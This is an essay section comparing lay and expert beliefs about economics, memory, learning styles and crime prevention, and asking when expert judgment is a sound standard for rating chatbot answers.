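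Experiments on simple purchases give Jern's argument only partial support. Johnson, Zhang and Keil asked people whether each side of various everyday transactions ended up better or worse off. Economists usually assume that both sides gain, since otherwise one of them would have refused. Econlib's *Win-Win Denial* quotes the researchers as concluding that people often deny this and see buyers as less likely to benefit than sellers. In the supplement to *Win–Win Denial* (2021), when Jenny buys an $8 bottle of olive oil at Anne's shop, 46.5% of people thought that both women gained, and 34.9% thought that Anne gained at Jenny's expense. For a $15 haircut, 60.5% thought that both sides gained. For a $33,000 car, 39.5% thought that the seller gained and the buyer lost.

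Shopping and haircuts are familiar exchanges, yet more than half of people did not think both sides gained from the olive oil sale, and about 40% did not think both gained from the haircut. But the question is ambiguous, and some people may have counted only money or assumed that a buyer who pays a fair price breaks even. The same people presumably buy olive oil without feeling cheated. Their behavior as shoppers may reflect a better understanding than their answers when a researcher asks them to judge a sale, and rating an answer is much more like judging a sale than shopping.

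Bhattacharjee and Dana (2024), in *Lay economic reasoning*, review the research and find that consumers and economists consistently differ in how they think about markets. They suggest that a single mental model underlies the differences, and that everyday experience reinforces it because consumers see some parts of a market and not others. This explains why buying things for decades doesn't correct the mistakes. A shopper sees the price and knows that the shop keeps the money, but doesn't see the shop's rent, its wages or the competitor that would open if profits were large.

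One result in the review doesn't depend on values. In *The Worst Economists in the World*, Stewart-Williams quotes a passage in which the public's average estimate of American companies' profit margin was 46.7%, when the true figure that year was 3%. Stewart-Williams concludes that everyday intuitions and economists' views have "almost no overlap". This overstates the gap, since households and economists largely agree about oil prices, saving and education. Across these studies, people go wrong most often when a less visible effect outweighs one they can see, such as a higher cost or a lost job.

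In *What is seen and what is not seen in the economy*, their reply to commentaries, Boyer and Petersen argue that evolved psychology explains why people notice some parts of the economy and miss others. With rent control, for example, people can see the tenant's lower rent but not the flat that a developer decides not to build.

### New homes and rents

In *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing*, Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija (2022) asked Americans in cities and suburbs what would happen if the number of homes in their region suddenly grew by 10%. Only about 30% to 40% thought that prices and rents would fall. The same people generally gave the right answer about supply increases in other markets, so they understood the principle but didn't apply it to homes.

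People may think new housing raises rents because new buildings often go up where rents are already rising, and the flats in them are expensive. They see construction and high rents together, but they can't see what rents would have been without the building. *Local Effects of Large New Apartment Buildings in Low-Income Areas* (Asquith, Mast and Reed, 2023) estimated this by comparing homes close to a new building with homes slightly farther away, and with homes near sites that developers built on later. Rents near the new buildings were about 6% lower than they would otherwise have been, because the new flats attracted well-off tenants who would have competed for older ones.

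Many people who doubt that new homes lower rents want cheaper housing, so their mistake leads them to doubt a policy that would help bring it about. In the survey by Nall and colleagues, nearly all renters and even a majority of homeowners said they would like housing in their city to become cheaper. Others oppose new building for reasons unrelated to rents, such as wanting less traffic or liking the street as it is. A rater can vote against more housing for such reasons without making a factual error, but it is an error to mark down an answer for correctly saying that new homes lower rents.

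People may not hold this belief firmly. *The Folk Economics of Housing* (2025), a later article by the same three researchers, found that beliefs about housing supply were weak and unstable. This suggests that many people had given the subject little thought, and some answers may be non-attitudes, given by people with no real opinion. People's tendency to blame developers and landlords was much more stable, and so was their support for price controls.

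Rent control also shows the difference between what people believe about a policy and what they want from it. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) studied an extension of rent control in San Francisco. Tenants in the newly controlled buildings were more likely to stay in their homes, as supporters had hoped, but landlords reduced the supply of rental housing in those buildings by 15%, for instance by selling flats to owner-occupiers. This probably raised rents for everyone else. A voter who knows all this can still support rent control for the sake of current tenants. An accurate answer has to report both effects, and a rater who knows of only one will tend to find the rest of the answer evasive or wrong.

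### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, prisoners serving long sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began meeting teenagers who had been in trouble or seemed likely to be. The prisoners shouted at them and described prison life in brutal detail to frighten them away from crime. A documentary about the visits, *Scared Straight!*, won an Academy Award, and other states copied the programme. According to the film, 16 of the 17 teenagers it followed stayed out of trouble for the next three months.

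That success rate doesn't show whether the visits helped, because the teenagers might have stayed out of trouble anyway. The criminologist James Finckenauer compared young people who went to Rahway with a similar group who did not. About 41% of the visitors committed a new offence in the following six months, against about 11% of the others. Nearly nine in ten of those who never saw the prison stayed out of trouble, so a film about them could have reported almost the same success rate.

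Later trials had the same result. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013) reviewed nine experiments with nearly a thousand young people, and combined the reoffending figures from the seven that had usable data. The programmes increased the odds of a new offence by a factor of about 1.7. If 30 in 100 young people would have offended without a visit, about 42 in 100 would have done so after one. Nobody knows exactly why. The visits may make prison life look exciting, or bring together teenagers who encourage one another.

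The evidence about public belief is less direct than for housing, because it consists mainly of the programme's popularity. A television series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, began in 2011, decades after the first poor results, and ran for several years. People with relevant training, including judges, police officers and prison staff, also supported the visits. They saw the frightened teenagers at first hand, but their work didn't give them a comparison group of similar teenagers who hadn't visited.

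Values explain much less of the disagreement about prison visits than about housing. Almost everyone who supports the visits wants fewer young people to commit crimes, so supporters and critics mostly disagree about what works. A few supporters may think that a young offender deserves a fright whatever its effect, and the trials can't prove them wrong. But a parent who asks a chatbot whether a prison visit would help their son is asking about the effect. Most raters would probably find an answer sensible if it warmly recommended the visit.

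## Lay and expert beliefs about the mind, memory and learning

People who expect a prison visit to scare teenagers out of crime are wrong about psychology as well as policy. Psychologists study how common such mistakes are by comparing the public's answers with researchers', as the economists did.

### Whether memory works like a video camera

For *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, Simons and Chabris (2011) surveyed 1,838 Americans by telephone and weighted their answers to match the national population. A recorded voice read each statement, and people pressed a key to show how far they agreed or that they didn't know. The researchers later gave the six statements about memory to people at a scientific conference. Their expert group was the 16 professors there who had studied memory for more than ten years.

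| Statement | Public who agreed | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| People with amnesia typically can't recall their own name or identity | 83% | 0 of 16 |
| People generally notice something unexpected, even when busy with something else | 78% | 3 of 16 |
| Memory records events accurately, like a video camera | 63% | 0 of 16 |
| Hypnosis helps witnesses recall a crime accurately | 55% | 0 of 16 |
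| A memory, once formed, does not change | 48% | 0 of 16 |
| One confident eyewitness should be enough to convict | 37% | 0 of 16 |

Amnesia after a brain injury usually prevents people from forming new memories, but they still know who they are. People with amnesia who forget their own names appear mostly in films. Hypnosis can lead witnesses to report more, but not more accurately. People remember an event by rebuilding it partly from what they know and expect, so a memory can change without their noticing.

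If raters voted as these people answered, the view that memory works like a video camera would win by 63% to 35%, nearly as large a margin as the mistaken view of interest rates and inflation. But the public split evenly on whether memories change, and 60% rejected convicting someone on the word of one witness. The last question is partly about values, since it concerns how much evidence a court should require.

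People who believed that memory works like a video camera were somewhat more likely to think that memories never change, but most of the other answers had little to do with one another. The mistakes therefore don't form a single folk theory of memory. Because different people were wrong about different statements, a developer couldn't solve the problem by removing a small group of badly informed raters.

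About 85% of respondents never pressed the key for "don't know", although a recorded voice on the telephone may encourage quick answers. Simons and Chabris suggest that people trust their vivid memories largely because they rarely see evidence that these are distorted. For example, a false memory of a wedding feels like a true one, and usually nobody has a recording to check it against.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they perfectly remember their brother saying something cruel at a wedding, but he denies it. A good reply would mention that either of them could be sincerely mistaken. A rater who thinks memory works like a recording may prefer a reply that treats the brother as a liar.

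### Stress and repressed memories

In *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory*, Marr, Otgaar and colleagues (2020) asked 109 American laypeople and 73 memory experts whether they agreed with 21 statements. About half of the experts studied eyewitnesses, and the others studied the basic processes of memory, for instance with lists of words. For some of the statements, the table gives the share of each group that agreed.

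| Statement | Laypeople | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses who are stressed during a crime are more likely to have repressed memories | 85% | 15% |
| Stress affects the memory of professionals, such as police officers, less than other people's | 64% | 16% |
| Moderate stress during a crime leads to better memory than low stress | 36% | 66% |
| Stress during an event improves memory for its central details only | 45% | 79% |
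| Very high stress makes testimony less accurate | 94% | 88% |
| Stress during a police interview makes memory less accurate | 82% | 78% |
| Stress during a crime affects a victim's memory more than a bystander's | 79% | 67% |

Laypeople and experts differ most on repression, the idea that the mind unconsciously blocks the memory of a traumatic event. A third of laypeople strongly agreed with the statement about it, while more than half of the experts strongly disagreed. This is as clear a case of shared error as any in economics, and it could do more harm, because someone who believes in repression might take a lack of any memory of abuse as a sign that abuse took place.

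Laypeople and experts differed reliably on only eight of the 21 statements. On some of these eight, most laypeople still agreed with the experts, but by a smaller majority. For example, 54% of laypeople and 92% of experts rejected the claim that stress has no effect on memory if the crime is short. With so few people, the researchers could have missed a moderate gap on the other 13 statements.

The memory experts also disagreed with one another. Among those who study basic processes, 78% agreed that stress during an event improves memory for it, compared with 32% of those who study eyewitnesses and 34% of laypeople. Marr and colleagues suggest that the two fields may reach different results because they use different kinds of stress and test memory after different delays. A developer who consulted only one group of experts on this question would be confident in an answer key that the other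 group would reject.

### What teachers believe about the brain

A "neuromyth" is a false but popular belief about the brain and learning. *Belief in neuromyths among primary school teachers* (Adiguzel, Potvin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,257 teachers in 11 countries and found 13 of 21 neuromyths prevalent in every country. More than 90% of the teachers accepted two of them: that pupils learn better when teaching matches their "learning style", and that teaching should take account of each pupil's dominant "intelligence", such as mathematical or verbal. *The Top 5 Myths Elementary Teachers Believe About the Science of Learning* (Sparks, 2025) lists three more that at least three-quarters of the teachers believed: that some people are "left-brained" and others "right-brained", that highly stimulating surroundings improve young children's brains, and that short coordination exercises improve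 brain function.

The teachers said they had picked up these beliefs mainly from teacher training, professional seminars, experience and intuition, with the media playing a minor part. Evolved intuitions or everyday experience may explain why people distrust foreign trade, but many of these teachers learned their mistaken beliefs in courses. If a developer hires teachers as expert raters for questions about education, their ratings may reflect these mistakes.

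### Testing learning styles

The belief in learning styles is partly true, because people do have fairly stable preferences for words, pictures or speech. But the evidence doesn't support the further claim that pupils learn more when lessons match their preference. *Neuromyths in Education*, an early survey of British and Dutch teachers, found that more than 80% correctly agreed that people have such preferences, but more than 90% agreed that matching lessons to them improves learning.

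Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, set out the experiment that would test this claim:

1. Sort students by style, for example into visual and verbal learners.
2. Within each group, assign students at random to a lesson in pictures or a lesson in words.
3. Give everyone the same test.
4. Check whether the lesson that works best for one group differs from the lesson that works best for the other.

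If students learn best when lessons match their learning style, visual learners must do better with pictures and verbal learners must do better with words. Results from visual learners alone can't show this. Suppose they score 70 after pictures and 60 after words, while verbal learners score 80 after pictures and 75 after words. Pictures were the better lesson for both groups, so the teacher gained nothing by sorting the class.

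Pashler and colleagues searched a literature of several thousand articles and found only one study that even arguably showed this pattern. It had serious weaknesses, such as leaving out unusual scores without explaining why. Several better experiments found no benefit. In one, Massa and Mayer gave students an electronics lesson with extra help in either text or diagrams. Matching the help to the student did not improve learning, whichever of nearly 20 measures they used to sort the students.

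The evidence has since become less one-sided. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that matching raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, a small but real benefit if we take the average at face value. However, only 11 of the 42 outcomes showed a benefit for at least two styles, as the belief requires, and only five of the studies met the researchers' standards of quality. They concluded that the benefits were too small and too rare to justify the effort. Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025) summarises a review of 17 meta-analyses, which found that matching had an effect of only 0.04. According to that review, researchers in many studies that seem to favour learning styles confused them with learning strategies, which are things a student does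 to learn.

An accurate answer to a parent's question would therefore be that children have preferences, that matching lessons to those preferences probably makes little difference, and that most children benefit from a mixture of words and pictures. An answer that there is "no evidence at all" for matching would be too strong, but a rater who has heard that learning styles are a myth might reward it.

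Teaching experience may not correct the belief in learning styles. The learning researcher Kristin Simmers told Sparks that a teacher who adds videos and hands-on activities to worksheets may well see pupils improve. The teacher then credits learning styles, although the variety may have helped everyone. Like the prison staff who watched frightened teenagers, the teacher has no comparison group.

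People also don't always act on statements they agree with. BOLD's *Why is the learning styles myth so popular?* describes a study in which Christine Bresnahan asked 60 teachers to choose between two lessons. One taught each pupil only in their preferred format, and the other taught everyone in all three formats. More than 80% of the teachers agreed that lessons could be tailored to learning styles, but only 46% chose the tailored lesson. Some considered which lesson would be easier to plan or manage. Choosing between lessons is closer to a rater's task than answering a true-or-false survey, so the result suggests that such surveys may overstate how often a false belief determines which answer a rater picks.

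### How much training helps

People with more education gave better answers about memory, but the improvement was modest. In the survey by Simons and Chabris, among respondents who gave an opinion, 78% of those without any college education believed that memory works like a video camera, as did 47% of those who had been to graduate school. People who had taken at least three psychology classes got an average of 2.7 of the six statements right, fewer than the three they would have averaged by tossing a coin.

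Studying psychology for a whole degree seems to correct more false beliefs. In *Myths in psychology*, Rodríguez-Prada, Orgaz and Cubillas (2022) asked 916 psychology students in Spain to rate 74 statements from 1 (certainly false) to 5 (certainly true). After the researchers reversed the scores of the true statements, the average was 2.6, slightly on the correct side of "don't know". Students in later years believed fewer myths, though this could be partly because students with weaker knowledge drop out. But students still believed some myths, most of all repression and learning styles, which averaged 4.3 and 4.2. The figure for repression may be slightly too high, because the statement said that people commonly *don't* repress traumatic memories, and a hurried reader could miss the negative.

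Rodríguez-Prada and colleagues also cite research showing that qualified psychologists hold some of the same misconceptions. Among teachers, *Dispelling the Myth* found that training in education or neuroscience reduced belief in neuromyths without eliminating it. According to a summary in *The Persistence of Neuromyths in the Educational Settings*, knowing a lot about the brain did not protect the British and Dutch teachers from believing neuromyths. A teacher who enjoys reading about the brain will come across sound findings and attractive myths in the same articles, and may find it hard to tell them apart.

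Most people assume that some differences are too small to perceive, so that someone comparing a bag of 3,000 grains of sand with a bag of 3,001 could only guess which is heavier. Psychologists once thought so too, and some textbooks still teach this mistaken view by defining a "just noticeable difference" as the point below which people can only guess. Modern theory has no such cut-off. In one large experiment, people who briefly saw groups of 50 and 51 dots picked the larger group 51.3% of the time, slightly but reliably more often than chance. Sanford and Halberda (2023), in *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law*, found that undergraduates taking a psychology course believed in the cut-off just as untrained adults did.

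A general warning to think critically does not replace knowledge. Rob Nash surveyed 570 trainee teachers in the UK and found that 87% believed in learning styles. He reminded some of the trainees to think critically. According to BOLD, this made them less likely to believe myths but also more sceptical of facts.

A job title is therefore poor evidence that someone can judge a claim, unless the job involves finding out whether that claim is true. Professors who have studied memory for a decade are good judges of whether it works like a video camera. Primary teachers know a lot about keeping 30 children interested, but nothing in their work shows them whether matching lessons to learning styles raises scores. For the same reason, a psychology degree is weak evidence that a rater will recognise a false claim about repression. A developer could check raters' expertise by asking each of them a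 few questions whose answers are well established.

### How researchers choose the statements

These surveys may make people look worse than they are, because they ask about mistakes that were already expected to be common. Simons and Chabris picked statements on which they expected the public to be wrong, and they warn against treating the results as a measure of how well people understand psychology in general. *Construction and validation of a multilingual diagnostic instrument for neuromyths* (Adıgüzel, Küçükkayhan and colleagues, 2025) took the false statements in the teachers' questionnaire from earlier research on neuromyths.

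The wording of the statements can also inflate estimates of false belief. If every statement is false, people who tend to agree with any statement will seem to believe a lot of myths. Simons and Chabris used only false statements, whereas the teachers' questionnaire included nine true ones. Rodríguez-Prada and colleagues report that estimates are lower when researchers balance the wording, and that offering a "don't know" option lowers them by about 8%. A few statements are also less clearly false than the answer key implies. Stimulating surroundings may not improve an ordinary child's brain, but, as Sparks notes, severe neglect can slow a child's development.

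What experts consider correct can also change. García, Carballo-Márquez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neuroscience beliefs in education among teachers in Argentina* that new research can alter which beliefs count as neuromyths. In the 1970s, psychologists themselves thought that people accurately recorded and recalled highly emotional events.

The objection is right that these surveys don't show that most of what people believe about the mind is false. Marr and colleagues chose statements for their relevance to eyewitnesses and to current research, whether or not they expected the public to be wrong, and found reliable differences on fewer than half. But premise 2 requires only that people make the same mistake about some of the questions that users ask, and the results for repression, the video camera and learning styles meet that requirement. A developer could estimate how many questions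 are affected by taking a random sample of what users ask about the mind and comparing laypeople's answers with researchers' answers.

### Where everyday understanding serves well

Laypeople and experts gave similar answers about the effects of stress during a police interview, probably because almost everyone has forgotten something familiar in an exam or a job interview and remembered it on the way home. People notice that kind of failure, but they can't notice that a memory has changed, or compare what they learned from a lesson in pictures with what they would have learned from the same lesson in words. Sanford and Halberda make the related point that intuitions about our own behaviour often serve us well when that behaviour follows the laws psychologists have discovered.

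People also practise reading one another every day. They find out quickly when a joke has hurt someone or an apology sounds insincere, because the other person reacts. An untrained rater can therefore probably judge whether a reply to a grieving user is kind or patronising, perhaps as well as a psychologist can. But if the same reply suggests that the user has repressed a memory of the death, skill with people won't help the rater see that this is doubtful, and the reply's kindness may make the suggestion easier to believe.

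## When experts are a sound standard for correct judgment

Someone who doubts premise 2 could accept every gap between the public's judgments and specialists' but object that the gaps show only disagreement. Calling the lay raters wrong assumes that the experts are right, and experts in economics, psychology and policy are often wrong. In 2020, for example, hundreds of psychologists and other behavioural scientists predicted how the pandemic would change American society, and their predictions were about as accurate as random guesses.

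The objection holds for some questions and not for others, because people ask experts for four different things. Rent control gives an example of each:

1. Reporting established findings: what happened to the supply of rental homes when San Francisco extended rent control?
2. Predicting new results: if researchers studied a similar law in another city, what would they find?
3. Forecasting events: will rents in that city be lower in three years?
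4. Deciding what ought to be done: should the city cap rents?

An economist can answer the question about San Francisco by citing the 15% fall that researchers measured, and anyone can check the citation, so the economist's own judgment hardly matters. It matters more for a prediction about another city, and still more for a forecast of rents in three years, which also depend on events such as a large employer leaving. Whether to cap rents is partly a question of values, and training in economics doesn't make a person's values correct.

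Many of the folk theories described so far conflict with established findings. Prison visits failed to keep teenagers out of trouble in the trials, and that result would stand even if every criminologist had expected the visits to work. The objection therefore does little damage to premise 2 for these beliefs. The objection is more serious when a developer pays experts to rate whole answers, because one paragraph of an answer about rent control can combine a study's findings, a guess about next year's rents and a policy recommendation.

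### What experience can teach

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when to trust an expert's intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters whose intuitions were excellent. They report that they expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They describe skilled intuition as recognition. For example, a neonatal nurse may sense that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive because she has seen many such babies, even if she can't at first explain what she noticed.

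Experts develop sound judgment only under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the signs an expert can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had a good chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker players sometimes lose good bets, but over many hands they learn which bets are good.

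A weather forecaster who predicts tomorrow's rain meets both conditions, because similar weather patterns recur and the forecaster learns within a day whether it rained. Forecasters predict hail less well than rain.

Therapists meet the conditions for part of their job. They usually see at once when a remark upsets a client, so after some years they should be good at choosing words. They have less chance to learn to predict whether therapy will prevent a relapse two years later, because feedback on long-term results is late, sparse and hard to interpret. Kahneman and Klein call this mix of skilled and unskilled judgment "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal among professionals. It encourages overconfidence, since therapists who are often right about how a session is going may feel equally sure about a client's long-term results.

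A macroeconomist's hunches about next year's inflation clearly fail Kahneman and Klein's feedback condition, though the two don't discuss macroeconomists. Central banks change interest rates only a few times a year, the effects take many months to appear, and meanwhile oil prices and taxes change too. After a wrong forecast, the economist can't easily tell which assumption was at fault.

The two conditions concern intuition, however. When an economist tells a user that higher interest rates tend to lower inflation, the claim comes from statistical studies of many past rate changes rather than personal experience. These studies try to separate the effect of the rates from that of other events, and they exist largely because nobody can learn the effect by watching. An economist who is poor at forecasting next December's inflation may therefore still be a good source on what past rate rises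 have done.

An expert's confidence doesn't help to tell skilled intuition from unskilled. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After each interview he felt he knew how well the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't tell whether an intuition is skilled by how it feels, so an outsider should look at the task and at the expert's opportunities to learn it.

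### Forecasts by political experts and psychologists

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting. Over 20 years, he asked 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for predictions inside and outside their own areas, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained people who read newspapers. Simple formulas that assumed recent trends would continue did better than the experts, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock himself concludes that political experts are seriously overconfident.

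How well experts forecast depended on how they thought. Tetlock called those who explained everything with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who combined many small and sometimes conflicting ideas "foxes". Foxes forecast more accurately and were better at changing their minds. Tetlock used the odds each expert had given in advance to calculate how far a surprising event should shift that expert's opinion. Foxes shifted their opinions by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by 19%, according to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*. A hedgehog who rates chatbot answers would presumably prefer a reply that traces inflation to a single cause, and would give clear reasons for the choice.

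Kahneman and Klein blame poor long-range forecasts more on the task than on the experts. They argue that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead, and ask what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls. They may be too pessimistic about forecasting in general, since Tetlock's later work for the American intelligence agencies suggested that it is possible to find and train good forecasters. But that work supports choosing people for their record of accurate forecasts, and few developers have such records for their raters.

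During the pandemic, in April and early May 2020, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues asked 717 scientists to predict how various aspects of American life would change (*On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, 2023). About 80% were psychologists, and the rest came from related fields such as economics and sociology. The researchers also asked 394 ordinary Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and later compared the predictions with national surveys and official figures.

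The scientists predicted the right direction of change over six months 50.5% of the time across ten topics. Over a year they were right only 35.1% of the time, though by then the researchers had good figures for just five topics. Laypeople were about as accurate. Scientists who said they had expertise in a topic predicted it no better than the others. When the researchers asked a new group in the autumn to estimate what had *already* changed, scientists were right 51.9% of the time, so surprise events don't fully explain the failure.

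The scientists' accuracy varied widely by topic. Over six months, 89% were right about depression and 73% about political polarisation, but only 17% were right about loneliness and 13% about life satisfaction. With ten topics and such uneven results, a slightly different list could have produced an average well above or below 50%, so the average is a poor estimate of how well psychologists predict in general. The comparison with laypeople is more reliable, because both groups faced the same topics. Experts can also share an error. Most of the scientists wrongly expected life satisfaction to fall, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer.

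The scientists were less confident than the public, and in that respect they did better. Their lower confidence was probably justified, since they seem to have answered mostly from general impressions. Hutcherson and colleagues also examined 719 statements psychologists made to the news media about the pandemic. Nearly half came with no justification, and the justifications psychologists did give referred to research only 21% of the time. An expert rater with a few minutes for each answer is likely to work in much the same way.

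### Predicting what a study will find

Predicting the result of an experiment should be easier than predicting the course of a pandemic, because the researcher controls the conditions. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested how well experts make such predictions, using a deliberately dull task. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes, and the researchers tried 18 ways of motivating them, such as a bonus, a gift to charity or a comparison with other people. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academic economists and psychologists the results for three of these and asked them to predict the average score for the other 15.

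The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results and was closer to them than 96% of the individual experts were. Averaging even five experts removed much of the error, but choosing a distinguished expert brought no benefit. Full professors were if anything less accurate than assistant professors, frequently cited researchers did no better than others, and having published on a particular kind of incentive didn't help in predicting its effect. The academics had expected the most cited among them to do best.

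DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from undergraduates, business students and 762 online workers. The experts' forecasts were closer to the actual scores, but the experts were no better at ranking the 15 incentives. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.83 for the experts. The lay forecasters' errors came mostly from consistently guessing too low, perhaps because the sliders started near the left.

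This is the best evidence here in favour of lay raters, because preference data also record an order rather than a size. But it is limited as evidence about economics. Everyone has done boring work for little money, so people could consult their own reactions, and they had no popular theory of key-pressing to mislead them. Their errors went in different directions, so averaging cancelled them out. Averaging would not have corrected the psychologists' forecasts of life satisfaction.

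Accuracy about one of the 15 incentives, a payment of four cents per 100 points, did pick out good forecasters. Everyone already knew the results for payments of nothing, one cent and ten cents, so a careful person could estimate the answer by interpolation. People who got it nearly right were also more accurate about the other 14 incentives. With such measures, DellaVigna and Pope could select a fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students who, as a group, outperformed the professors by 15%.

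### Three economists and a test built from published findings

EconCausal is a test for language models that comes closer to the questions users ask. To build it, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, began with working papers that leading economics and finance journals had gone on to publish. They turned the papers into questions in four steps:

1. A language model read each paper three times and listed causes and their effects, such as a rise in the minimum wage and its effect on employment. The researchers kept the pairs that appeared in at least two of the readings, and labelled each effect as an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or a mixture.
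2. The model summarised the setting of the study, such as the country, the period and the people affected, and the method the study used.
3. For each finding in an empirical paper, the model corrected the summary where that finding came from a narrower setting.
4. Three other models scored every finding for accuracy and clarity, and the researchers discarded the weakest 27%.

This left 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers. Three economics professors checked a sample of 206 candidates. They approved 87% of those that had passed the last step, so the answer key is good but not perfect.

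The benchmark has three tasks. In Task 1, the model is given a setting, a cause and an outcome, and predicts which of the four labels the study reported. Task 2 adds the result of a related study from a different setting. For example, the model is told that a higher subsidy led more people to take up insurance in a Chinese province, and must predict the effect of subsidies in an American insurance exchange. Task 3 is the same as Task 2, except that the researchers falsify the related study's result without warning the model.

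Lee and colleagues then gave the same three economists ten questions per task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on those questions. The closed models are commercial ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the open models are ones anyone can download, such as Llama.

| Task | Economists | Closed models, average | Open models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, economics | 35.6 | 55.8 | 47.9 |
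| Task 1, finance | 70.0 | 91.7 | 85.5 |
| Task 2, all questions | 70.0 | 68.9 | 61.0 |
| Task 2, where the two studies had different results | 47.2 | 36.3 | 22.6 |
| Task 3 | 23.3 | 50.3 | 39.0 |

The sample is far too small to prove that chatbots know more economics than economists. Each task rests on 30 human answers to 20 different questions, because all three economists answered the same five questions and then five more each. A score of 70% means 21 correct answers, and even if the 30 answers were independent, the economists' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%, so the difference from the closed models on Task 2 is meaningless. The larger gap on Task 3 is less likely to be luck, but the three may not be typical economists. Two of them helped to write the paper, and many of the questions fell outside their specialities.

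The low scores on Task 3 may not reflect poor economics either. The economists had no reason to suspect the supplied finding was false, and relying on published research is usually sensible. They also had to answer without looking anything up, whereas an economist advising a city on rent control would read the studies first.

Task 2 of the benchmark includes 415 pairs of comparable findings. In 124 of them, the two studies reported different kinds of result, and in 50 of those 124, one study found an increase in its setting while the other found a decrease. The researchers chose pairs in which one paper cited the other, so the share may differ elsewhere. But these differences suggest that a single sound study from another country is often not enough to mark a rater or a chatbot wrong.

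### When experts disagree with one another

Experts who set the standard also need to agree on it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages from people with problems such as depression, psychosis or an eating disorder. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session in which they practised with the scales and discussed their differences.

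Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between the raters or chance. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists' figures ranged from 0.087, for whether a reply made a chatbot's limits clear, to 0.295, for how well it showed that it had taken in the user's message. They disagreed more about replies on hallucinations, suicide and self-harm than about replies on attention disorders.

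In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists gave clear but incompatible reasons for their scores. The first checked mainly whether a reply could hurt someone, and was lenient about the rest. The second worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never seek help. The third, who gave the lowest scores overall, thought that a reply suited to one culture could be wrong for another, and wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so the third psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 for making limits clear. The first was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy. When the first gave a 4 and the third a 2, the average was a 3, a score that neither psychiatrist thought was right.

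Much of this disagreement is about what a chatbot ought to do, which better knowledge of psychiatry wouldn't settle. But the psychiatrists also agreed poorly, at 0.204, on whether replies matched the clinical evidence, which is supposed to be a question of fact. The statistic may exaggerate the problem for preference data. It counts a rater who is always one point stricter as disagreeing, even though that rater would choose the same reply from every pair as the others. It also falls when the replies are all of similar quality. Even so, the scores for making limits clear would be poor preference data, because a psychiatrist who gives nearly every reply a 2 hardly distinguishes between them.

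Experts' own judgments also change over time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine language-technology researchers and IT professionals scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the others moved up or down by one point. The sample could have been as small as eight scores, so the exact figure means little, but the changes are a reason not to treat one expert's score as a fixed truth.

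The experts' explanations of their scoring didn't help much either. Lin and colleagues adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert. Adding the expert's written criteria to a description of their background made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts. Perhaps the experts relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words, or perhaps their criteria, written only after scoring, were partly a rationalisation. The model also matched the experts' scores much better for technical validity, which someone can judge largely from the proposal, than for innovativeness, which requires knowing what else exists.

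### Choosing between lay opinion, expert opinion and evidence

A developer who finds that lay and expert raters disagree can ask the following questions about the disputed claim, in this order:

1. Is it a claim about what ought to be done? If so, nobody's expertise settles it. Experts can still check whether the answer describes the effects of each option correctly.
2. Have researchers measured the answer, in more than one sound study and in circumstances like the user's? If so, the published evidence overrides both lay and expert opinion.
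3. If not, do the experts make this kind of judgment often and soon find out whether they were right, or have they been accurate on similar questions with known answers? If so, their opinion overrides lay opinion.
4. If none of this applies, neither group should override the other. The better answer is the one that admits the uncertainty, and the average of several independent experts is a safer guide than any one of them.

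The second question calls for more than one study because published findings can fail to replicate, as happened with the claim that explaining a policy moderates people's politics. Evidence can't replace experts altogether, because it takes training to judge whether a study is sound and whether an American result applies in Lagos. But a developer should ask experts what studies have found, and request those studies, rather than ask which answer they prefer.

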